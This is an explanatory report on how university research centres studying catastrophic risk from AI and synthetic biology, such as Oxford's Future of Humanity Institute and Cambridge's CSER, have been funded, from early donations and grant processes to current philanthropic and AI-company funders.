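# How university research on catastrophic risk from AI and synthetic biology is funded

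## What are these centres, and how is university research normally paid for?

A small number of university centres study how artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and building of biological parts and organisms, could do harm on a global scale. Risks of that size are called catastrophic. The narrower term "existential risk" covers those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, for example, wrote about how to design AI agents that let people shut them down. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humans extinct. According to its *About us* page, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has run workshops on the Biological Weapons Convention and on gene drives, which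 are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Little of this work needs a laboratory, so salaries are the main cost.

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, catastrophic risk research had no department, journal or public funding programme of its own. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI initially had none of these. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, but the institute's early record fits it. Its papers on risk appeared in whichever journals would accept them, including *Nature*, *Risk Analysis* and the *Journal of Risk Research*. Its first major project, which the European Union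 funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement.

### Where research money comes from

A university's core budget is the money it controls itself, mainly student fees, public block grants and income from its endowment (the gifts it has invested). In Britain, fees are the largest part. They brought in £28.3 billion in 2024-25, 52 per cent of all university income, according to Times Higher Education's *How UK higher education's financial model broke in 2024-25*. The core budget pays most permanent academics, who both teach and do research, so a historian or philosopher in such a post can write a book without applying for a grant.

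British universities receive public money for research by two routes, a system called dual support. The first is project grants, which the research councils of UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder) award by competition after expert review. These grants cover up to 80 per cent of a project's full cost. The second is the block grant, which in England is mostly "quality-related" (QR) funding. A formula sets each university's share based on the quality, volume and relative cost of its research, and the university can spend the money as it likes. A new group therefore has to persuade its university to pass on some of the block grant.

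The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), a yearly costing exercise by the English higher education regulator, puts the research income of British universities at £12.8 billion. Research councils supplied 24 per cent of that, block grants 19 per cent, other government departments 14 per cent, and British charities 11 per cent. Another 12 per cent came from "industry", a category that includes overseas charities, so a research grant from an American foundation to an Oxford centre counts as industry money. The national figures therefore cannot show how much British research depends on foreign philanthropy.

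American universities rely more on central government. They spent $117.7 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government provided 55 per cent of this, the universities themselves 26 per cent, nonprofit organisations 5.7 per cent and business 5.4 per cent. The federal government has no general equivalent of the British block grant.

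Universities can pay for research when they choose to, but the 26 per cent figure overstates how much they do. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field* splits the $30.2 billion into $21.3 billion for research that universities financed themselves, $1.9 billion for their agreed share of other people's projects, and $7.1 billion for costs that outside sponsors did not cover. Counting only the first of these, American universities financed about 18 per cent of their research. The British equivalent is about 19 per cent of research costs, though the two countries count costs differently.

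The mix of funders also differs sharply by field. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, federal agencies paid for about 66 per cent of American university research in computer science, 21 per cent in political science and 8 per cent in the humanities. Universities themselves paid for 71 per cent of humanities research. Nonprofits, which fund only a small share of research overall, paid for 20 per cent in political science. If Britain is at all similar, a centre that starts in a philosophy faculty, as FHI did, starts in a field where large outside grants are rare and teaching posts pay most academics' salaries.

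The other funders are foundations, private donors and companies. A foundation usually wants a proposal beforehand and reports afterwards. A donor may ask for less, and may give either money to spend or capital to invest. An endowed chair, for example, is a professorship paid for from the yearly income on an invested gift. A company pays for an agreed piece of work under contract. Universities often handle these kinds of funding through separate offices. The chart in Imperial College London's *Joint Research Office* (2015) shows that office handling research grants and contracts, and the fundraising staff handling donations.

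FHI drew on all of these sources at one time or another. The donor James Martin gave the first money through an Oxford school then named after him. The European Research Council, a public body, awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty, and the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy later became the largest funder. The insurer Amlin paid for a study of whether insurers create a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the Amlin work useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute.

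### What the money may be spent on

These sources differ largely in the conditions they place on spending. A centre may spend restricted funding only on the project or purpose that the funder names. It may spend unrestricted funding, also called general support, on any part of its work, including an administrator's salary or an idea that arose after the proposal was submitted.

FHI's funding in its first years was mostly restricted. It had three salaried researchers besides its director. In a comment that Sandberg reprints, one member complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and so do less relevant work. In practice, though, staff on the enhancement project delivered what the grant required and used the remaining time for the questions they cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, and Sandberg concedes that some were probably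 written to satisfy grants. He concludes from the institute's nineteen years that long-term, loosely restricted funding is worth more than a large amount of funding.

Even research funded by an unrestricted grant has indirect costs, or overheads, which are the costs of the buildings, libraries and administration that all projects share. British universities add these, the time of permanent staff and a margin for future investment to the costs a project incurs directly, and call the total the full economic cost. If a project's full economic cost is £250,000, a research council pays at most £200,000 and the university covers the rest.

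When a grant doesn't cover the full cost of a project, the university can take the difference from its block grant or from teaching. Fees from overseas students exceed the cost of teaching them, and the surplus helps to cover research, which as a whole costs universities far more than it brings in (UKRI, 2025). Charities often pay less of the full cost than the research councils do, so Research England, which distributes the English block grant, includes money in it to support charity-funded work. A successful application therefore commits the university to spending money of its own, which is one reason so many people have to approve each application.

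### The life of one grant

An application for a grant to pay one new researcher for two years needs a principal investigator, who holds the grant and is responsible for it. The investigator usually already has a post at the university. In the University of Oxford's medical departments, which publish their procedure, the investigator first talks to a local grants team, obtains permission from the head of department or division, and has the project costed with the university's software. The university's central Research Services office then asks for at least five working days to check the application before it goes to the funder. Meanwhile, the researcher whom the grant would pay may be working elsewhere, or in the same department on an earlier grant that is nearing its end.

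If the funder agrees, it writes to the investigator, but the university has to accept the award. According to the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, Research Services reviews and signs the contract, and the local grants office compares the award with the original costing, before the project receives a code in the accounts. Under the University of Reading's *Open Competition Grants Handbook*, the research office likewise accepts the award on behalf of the university. Funders also treat the university as a party to the grant. For example, the grant terms of PSPA (2024), a British medical charity, define the "Grant Holder" as the host institution and the principal investigator together. A centre inside a university is normally not a separate legal entity, so it cannot sign the contract itself.

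This stage can be slow. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's administrators counted 308 emails before the institute could spend it. They called this number "one Oxford". The story comes from one side of a long quarrel with the philosophy faculty, and nobody has published a comparable count for other departments, so it doesn't show what is usual.

The university then advertises the post, a panel chooses a candidate, and the university issues the contract. The researcher is employed by the university, not the funder, even if the funder refers to "our" fellows in its publicity. A centre can have the money for a post and still be unable to hire. In 2018 FHI won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, but a large part of it stayed unspent because, according to Sandberg, the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze them.

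While the project runs, the university charges the researcher's salary to the project's accounting code. The University of Northampton's *Managing your award* sets out typical rules. Spending must match the budget and fall between the project's start and end dates, and the investigator and the department pay any cost that the funder will not allow. If hiring takes six months of a fixed two-year term, the new researcher gets eighteen months of work unless the funder agrees to an extension.

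When the grant ends, it stops paying the researcher's salary. The university employs the researcher until the contract ends, and after that only if someone finds more money. A new grant or the core budget could provide it. UKRI lists bridging gaps between project grants among the uses of the block grant, but the university decides whether a department spends it that way.

### Posts and contracts

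Soft money is the usual name for outside funding that pays a salary and ends on a set date. Staff who depend on it normally have fixed-term contracts that end when the grant does. A permanent post has no end date, and the university's core budget generally pays for it. In the United States the most secure form of permanent post is tenure, which protects a professor from dismissal except on narrow grounds. Research staff who work with a tenured professor may still have to raise part or all of their own pay.

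Short contracts are sometimes the institute's choice rather than the funder's. FHI offered terms of two or three years partly because, Sandberg says, it wanted to take chances on unusual people and Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone. It might have hired the same way with permanent funding, at least at first.

Many universities also allow only certain grades of staff to be principal investigators, often those with permanent or long contracts. A researcher on soft money may therefore need a senior colleague to apply for the grant that would extend the researcher's job, even if the researcher wrote most of the proposal. An ordinary department has plenty of such colleagues, but a centre made up of a director and a dozen people on fixed terms may have only one or two.

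### The main centres

The groups in the table differ in how they began and how firmly established they are at their universities. CSER was founded in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 as a ten-year, £10 million venture, so its original term ends in 2026. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has housed both centres since 2023, still lists them on its 2026 website. At Oxford, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute have closed, and the AI governance group has left the university.

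| Centre | University | Founded | First funder | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Johns Hopkins | 1998* | unchecked | open in 2025* |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | James Martin, through the James Martin 21st Century School | closed 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | – | open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | open |
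| Center for Human-Compatible AI | California, Berkeley | 2016* | Open Philanthropy* | open in 2025* |
| Governance of AI Program, within FHI | Oxford | 2017 | – | left in 2021; now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | – | closed at the end of July 2025 |

A dash means the centre's own history (or FHI's history, for the governance programme) does not name a first funder. An asterisk marks an entry that still needs to be checked against the centre's own page.

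## How were the first centres financed?

### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2016

In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of it provided FHI's first funding. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, writes that Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from another Oxford philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff also told a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. The details are unclear after twenty years, but in both versions FHI owed its first money more to personal contact than to a formal application.

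The first award was enough to pay a few people for three years. Martin's school at Oxford, now the Oxford Martin School, then extended it. Sandberg lists the main sums that followed.

| Source of FHI's money | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006 to 2012 |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012 to 2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013 to 2016 |
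| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |

These come to about £4.2 million. Sandberg says that 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, which roughly matches the amounts in the table. He also mentions £225,000 from a private donor to supplement the second Martin School award. It isn't clear whether the £760,000 includes this, but the shares hardly change either way.

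Sandberg's percentages omit the European Union project on human enhancement, a Leverhulme Trust grant on population ethics, and $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015. Public funders therefore paid for some of FHI's early work, although his split puts their share at zero. He gives no amount for the European project. The split is best read as a description of the institute's main backers.

Martin's first £1.3 million works out at roughly £200,000 a year over the whole period, which fits an institute with a director and three researchers. The second award was larger per year and paid for a specific programme on the effects of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The programme's remit was broad enough for two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, to develop a new way of estimating which jobs machines could do. They produced the much-quoted estimate that 47 per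 cent of jobs might be at risk from automation.

By the spring of 2014 FHI had grown, but its funding was no more secure. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records what the institute's manager said about its finances. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned that he might have asked easy questions, but most of what he recorded is figures. The institute had an annual budget of about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. More than 80 per cent of it came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, after which FHI had no guaranteed grant income. Beckstead doesn't name the projects, but they were probably the Martin School programme and the work for Amlin.

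The salary of FHI's director, Bostrom, depended on a grant, unlike that of the head of an ordinary philosophy department. The project that paid it also funded visitors, conferences, workshops and the website, and was due to end in August 2015. If FHI failed to replace that funding, it would lose the money for its director's salary and most of its general running costs at the same time, even though other grants might still have a year or more to run.

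Most of the remaining money came from one donor, Alexander Tamas, who paid for a single researcher, Daniel Dewey, until the summer of 2015. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general-purpose funds, or roughly seven weeks' spending. It had recently used some of its reserves to pay two researchers whose grants had ended before the next ones began. Ó hÉigeartaigh said such gaps were frequent, and he wanted another £50,000 or so to cover them.

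Beckstead also asked what FHI would do with more money. With an extra £60,000, it would have offered prizes for student theses on its topics, flown in journalists, and added to its reserves. None of this is expensive, but institutional funders seldom pay for it. With £600,000, it would have spent much of the money on keeping and supporting its existing staff, by hiring managers and assistants, securing Bostrom's salary, moving some researchers off restrictive grants, and extending the contracts of others. Hiring people in new areas, including synthetic biology, came last on the list.

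The institute was also losing candidates. About eighteen months earlier it had advertised one job and found four people it wanted to hire, but it had money for only one. It hired a second a year later, and a third went to a different project within a couple of months.

### Seed money at Cambridge

CSER started with much less. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype. All three had other full-time jobs. Tallinn gave £60,000 in seed money to prepare the centre for larger funding. According to Beckstead, this paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel by senior academics, a little administrative help, a website and some workshops. A further £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and raise his time on CSER from 30 to 80 per cent of full time, but neither sum paid for a researcher.

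Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York, soon joined Tallinn as donors. CSER thanked them for supporting the coming year's activities, which it listed as workshops and lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, building a research network, and work with the media.

A new centre needs this kind of money because a grant can't pay for the work of applying for it. A large bid to a research funder needs senior academics from several departments who agree to lead parts of the work, a research plan that makes sense to all of them, a budget, and usually months of correspondence. A professor with a full-time job has little time to organise this, so CSER paid a coordinator to do it. Workshops also helped, because they introduced possible collaborators to one another and gave the centre something to show funders before it had any research. Rees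 organised two, for senior scientists and policymakers. Even so, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that he had more opportunities than he had time to pursue, and he wanted £25,000 to £35,000 for an assistant.

In 2014 CSER also obtained a pledge of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last three years. It wanted to spend this on a postdoctoral researcher, but the post would have cost about £70,000 a year, so it still had to find another £20,000 a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't think one researcher would be much of a test of the idea, and wanted a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs.

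Another possible use for the pledge was to attract matching funds, which many funders offer on condition that others contribute a set share. A foundation that usually paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER. If CSER could count its donations towards the other half, a pledge of £50,000 would bring in another £50,000. Matching makes a small donation more valuable to a centre, but only if the larger funder agrees to contribute.

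### Why a highly rated bid can fail

CSER's founders had hoped to avoid building up funds slowly from small sums. They applied to the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER reported that the application was "highly ranked" but that the council didn't select it in the final round. Beckstead's notes describe a recent large application, apparently this one, for work that would have cost around £5 million. The grant would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator.

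A proposal can be rated highly and still be rejected. A public funder normally sets the budget for a competition before it knows how many good applications it will get. Expert reviewers mark the proposals, a panel ranks them, and the funder works down the list until the money runs out. If thirty proposals are good enough to fund and the budget covers twelve, eighteen applicants will receive favourable reviews but no funding. One unconvinced reviewer can decide the result for a proposal close to the cut-off.

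Proposals in new and interdisciplinary fields are more likely to face an unconvinced reviewer. A panel may have no specialist in existential risk, so a philosopher, a biologist and a computer scientist each judge a proposal that is mostly outside their subject. Each may like the part they understand and doubt the rest. A proposal in an established discipline can be just as ambitious without making reviewers question whether its field exists.

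A reviewer could also have been cautious about CSER without being hostile to its subject. The centre had no research staff at the time and was asking for enough money to employ about ten people. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that finding the right full-time director could be a significant hurdle, and that the last four or five postdocs might also be hard to find.

CSER's funding and mission could puzzle outsiders. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised the centre's first research jobs on an online forum in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*. One reader replied that CSER had "sort of unconventional funding and a really broad mission statement", and asked which journals its researchers would publish in and what jobs they could get two years later. Price answered that they would mostly publish in the journals of their home disciplines and continue their careers there. This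 was reasonable advice for an applicant, but it also meant that a panel looking for the field's record would have had to search the journals of many other fields.

The European Research Council did later fund work on such topics, giving FHI the €2 million already mentioned. By then FHI had a ten-year record, and its project addressed the fairly well-defined question of how to make better decisions than the precautionary principle allows when nobody knows the odds. CSER had asked it to fund a new centre and a new science. Two decisions are too few to show what the council's panels cared about, but the difference between the bids fits Sandberg's list of what academic funders like.

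Even a successful public bid might not have changed the centres' finances much. In April 2014 FHI was in the final round for a small joint grant from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public funder for the humanities. The grant would have paid a fraction of Sandberg's salary and half of a postdoc's for a year. CSER helped a candidate apply for a grant to study the extreme risks of cooling the planet by putting sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Because the centre had no climate scientist, it arranged for a specialist in Germany to advise him and host him for part of the project. The funder turned that proposal down too.

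### The money that arrived in 2015

The finances of CSER and FHI both improved greatly in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then paid for a $10 million programme of research grants. Ough calls this the first major funding for work on AI safety.

Applicants to the competition only had to show that they had a good way of studying the subject. Musk and the Future of Life Institute had already decided that it deserved money, whereas applicants to a research council would have had to convince reviewers of that too. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round (about £1.2 million at the exchange rate of the time), as much as the whole second Martin School award. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) mentions one result, a joint Oxford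 and Cambridge group called the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led.

Sandberg dates the rise in FHI's income to the success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Musk publicly praised. In 2009 Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The work took about five years, longer than the three-year term of FHI's first award. A grant for the original book might well have required him to deliver that one instead. It is hard to say how much of the new money was due to *Superintelligence*, because AI was also improving quickly then and attracting attention for other reasons.

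In the spring of 2015, CSER at Cambridge could finally hire, and it advertised for up to four postdocs on what PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral researcher* describes as a two-year project. Most of the jobs were for planned research under a senior academic. For example, the economist Partha Dasgupta would supervise work on the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risks, and the conservation biologist William Sutherland would supervise attempts to spot new risks early. CSER also had some postdoctoral money with few conditions, and invited applicants to propose their own projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that later rounds would probably be more constrained, because the centre would need specific people for specific grants.

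In October 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began a three-year project with money from a private foundation, and that autumn it advertised four jobs on the project. Three were for research on set topics, such as how the culture of science affects the handling of extreme risks. The fourth was for a project manager, whose duties included helping to find more funding. CSER had used Jaan Tallinn's seed money in much the same way, to help it seek further grants.

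Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a plan for researchers to start with a rough model of what it takes to study and manage such risks, test parts of it, and improve it as they learned what worked. They would also enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem. The foundation filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests that it had no regular programme for this kind of work, though unlike a research council it could fund the project without one.

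The Templeton project may have resulted from an application that CSER was preparing in 2014, when Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead about a £1.5 million bid to "a major foundation". Beckstead's notes don't name the foundation, but they record that £1.5 million to £2 million would pay for a director, four postdocs and half an administrator for three years. The Templeton project's length and staffing are similar.

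By late 2015 the centre was planning for nine or ten postdocs within a year. Before that September it had none.

### From three years to five

The Templeton project ended in September 2018. CSER then received a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that Trinity College set up to support research and education at Cambridge, with matching funds from other donors. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced that this and other new grants would support the centre from 2019 to 2024. They thanked ten funders by name, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation (an environmental charity), Ahren Innovation Capital (an investment firm) and, again, the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

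Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote that CSER had gone from being a "start-up" to "an established part of the landscape". That may have been true of its reputation, but its finances changed less. The new grant also had an end date, and the centre still depended on outside donors. The five-year term did give the centre time to plan, and the money came from a source much closer to the university than any earlier donor, though not from the university's own budget.

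The longer list of funders probably made CSER safer than FHI had been in 2014, when the end of two projects would have removed more than four-fifths of FHI's budget. How much safer depends on how evenly the ten funders contributed, and the announcement doesn't give amounts. Having many funders may also mean more work, because each may want its own proposals, reports and meetings, and a small centre has few people to deal with them.

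### Two centres that began with one large grant

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had a quicker start. In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in all subjects, announced that it would fund new research centres with up to £10 million each over ten years. Each university could lead only one bid. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a research manager at a university other than Cambridge, describes having to publicise the scheme, collect short proposals from academics and choose fairly among them before the Trust saw any of them. Cambridge faced the same rule, so it had to choose a proposal on AI over anything else its academics might have wanted to put forward. This choice was a valuable form of support that does not appear in any accounts.

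CSER had developed the proposal with Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. It suited the scheme well because the Trust came close to requiring a mixture of disciplines, which can count against a bid elsewhere. The Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Bournemouth University, advising its staff about a later round, said that the Trust was known for supporting riskier research and hoped for bids in which the humanities and social sciences played a real part. According to the Leverhulme Trust (2016), the other three centres it chose were for forensic science at Dundee, materials design at Liverpool and climate change at Sheffield.

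Tallinn and CSER's other early donors could take some credit for the Leverhulme Centre's £10 million award, because their money had paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and he helped to develop the proposal. The known seed money came to less than £100,000, but comparing the two sums overstates its effect. Price held a senior chair, Cambridge is a strong applicant for almost anything, and the events of 2014 and 2015 had made the subject much easier to explain. CSER still had to raise money for itself, because the Leverhulme Centre was a separate organisation with a broader remit, which included nearer-term questions such as autonomous weapons.

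In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the grant to pay for about ten postdocs at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London, Berkeley and elsewhere. The grant averaged £1 million a year, shared among four universities. This was more than FHI's entire budget in 2014, but each university's share was small.

The length of the award mattered more than its yearly value. The centre planned for an executive director to start in October 2016 and most of its researchers in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement. A three-year grant running from the announcement would have been almost half over by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that ten years of funding would help make the field one where good researchers could expect lasting careers, although a postdoc's contract would normally be much shorter than the grant.

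The Leverhulme Centre also received money from other funders. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, gave it a grant to study how different cultures imagine AI, according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of English. But the Leverhulme Centre began with a core of staff and could add project grants to it, while CSER had to build its core from project grants.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also led Berkeley's part of the Leverhulme Centre. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it about $5.5 million over five years. Russell already had a permanent professorship, so his job didn't depend on the grant. Price's chair gave CSER a similar advantage, and in 2015 the centre took over half of his time while he remained in the philosophy faculty. FHI had to pay a professor's salary from its project money and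 find new funding for it each time a project ended.

### After the ten years

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that the centre would try "to build longer-lasting funding on top of" the Leverhulme award. In 2023 the University of Cambridge moved the centre and CSER into the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a newer centre for "human-inspired" AI. The institute also teaches master's and doctoral students.

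In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members across all three centres, who would teach in that academic year. At least two, both at the centre for human-inspired AI, are assistant professors. Universities normally pay for teaching posts from their core budgets, so Cambridge may have begun to take on some of the cost that grants used to cover. It's unclear whether another large grant will follow the Leverhulme Trust's. The new posts also don't fully replace the old ones, because a lecturer has to spend part of the week teaching, while a postdoc on the Leverhulme grant could spend nearly all of it on research.

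## Who pays for university research on AI risk now?

Private donors now give far more to work on AI risk than they did when the Leverhulme Trust promised Cambridge £10 million over ten years. Most of the money whose recipients are public goes to independent nonprofits, which can hire staff and sign contracts themselves. Universities receive a small part of it.

### The two donors that publish yearly totals

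The largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker that supported FHI under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These figures are for money promised rather than paid, so a three-year grant may count in full in its first year.

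The announcement lists four AI grants, which total about $308 million. Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gets $160 million. Redwood Research gets more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, gets $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gets $10 million to help set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. None of the four grants goes to an existing university centre, but Coefficient Giving presumably chose its most striking examples, and it gives no separate figure for universities.

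Coefficient Giving also makes much smaller grants. *Request for Proposals*, a call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, offered academics and others between $200,000 and $2 million a year, typically for one or two years. A grant at the top of that range would exceed FHI's entire 2014 budget. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that quotes the original text, a 2025 call for technical research in 21 areas was worth roughly $40 million or more. If Coefficient Giving spent about that much, the call accounted for roughly a ninth of its total for the year.

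Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, now gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the assessment of applicants for him. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million. The 88 recommendations listed range from about $16,000 to just over $2 million, with a median of about $240,000. Most are for general support of an organisation or a particular group within one.

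Three of the 88 grants name a university as the recipient. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, part of the Martin School, where FHI started, was due $311,000. A laboratory at Cornell was due $170,000 and one at Toronto $101,000. The three make up 1.7 per cent of the round. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that receives money for other groups, got another $860,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. If both count as university work, the share rises to about 4 per cent.

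The list shows only successful applicants, so universities may have asked for little. They are free to apply, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets separate laboratories at one university submit their own proposals. Universities would still have received little from a bigger budget. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how the same assessments would distribute extra money. Universities would have received about 3 per cent of it, whether the extra was $5 million or $15 million.

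Tallinn's giving also varies from year to year. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million in grants organised by another group, Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn can also give outside the rounds. For 2026 the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million, including new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

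### Calls for academic researchers

The 2026 call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, looks more like an ordinary research competition. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, over one to three years. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits could apply. The foundation preferred proposals from several investigators working together, and it capped indirect costs at 10 per cent. The call gives no overall budget, so its size is hard to compare with that of the other funders' programmes.

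Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) says the foundation prefers to send the whole award to the lead researcher's institution, which then passes on the partners' shares. If a university leads a project with a nonprofit, the university's accounts may therefore include the nonprofit's share. If the nonprofit leads, the university's share may appear as part of the nonprofit's grant.

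Applicants could also ask for computing time, or for money to buy it. Computing is a large cost for researchers who test or train large AI systems, and one that a philosophy institute such as FHI mostly didn't have. A grant that would once have paid for several postdocs may now support fewer people because part of it goes to computing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation offers smaller grants for research on what happens when many AI systems interact. Its call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which Schmidt Sciences partly funds, offers two levels of grant, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, for one or two years. Even the larger grants would pay only for a small team.

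Governments also fund this work. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, created the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI added $7.5 million in February, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers. OpenAI noted that the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Extra money at that stage can fund good proposals just below the cut-off.

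Other public funders' spending is harder to estimate. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious and risky research, reportedly set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reportedly ran a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Both programmes began before 2025, and neither sum is a yearly total. UKRI and the NSF also fund AI research through their ordinary grant competitions. A project on why a machine-learning system fails in unfamiliar conditions may help prevent a catastrophe even if it never mentions one. Any estimate of total public funding therefore depends on how much ordinary computer science one counts.

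### Money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a large funder of university research on AI risk. It has made "AI resilience" one of its first three programmes. According to an update from OpenAI, the programme covers independent testing of AI models, better industry standards, foundational safety research and some biosecurity.

The OpenAI Foundation has already given universities large sums for other subjects. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for universities and nonprofits to create and preserve medical and biological data. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI in social services, the arts and local journalism. Neither programme pays for research on catastrophic risk, but a foundation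 that can give $125 million to one area of science could give a similar amount to AI safety.

The company makes its own, much smaller grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards for 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the projects share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. That is about $71,000 in cash per project. OpenAI received proposals from more than 400 applicants. One recipient, Yonsei University in Seoul, will use AI to study how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government, a topic that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

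The projects last six months, as does the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which pays outside researchers and gives them access to models and technical help (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026). A university can take that long to hire someone, so grants of this length mainly suit people who already have a job or can take leave from one.

Current and former staff of AI companies may give more than the companies do. Many own shares that have become very valuable. Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible surge in philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much will arrive or when. Gifts from individuals are often private, so nobody can yet produce a reliable total.

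### How the funders choose

At Coefficient Giving, a programme officer investigates a possible grant and recommends whether to make it. A grant can start with an application, but an officer may also approach a group and encourage it to ask for more money. The officer talks to the people who would do the work, examines their plans and budget, and may recommend general support if the group as a whole seems good. A typical grant then needs the active approval of one other person.

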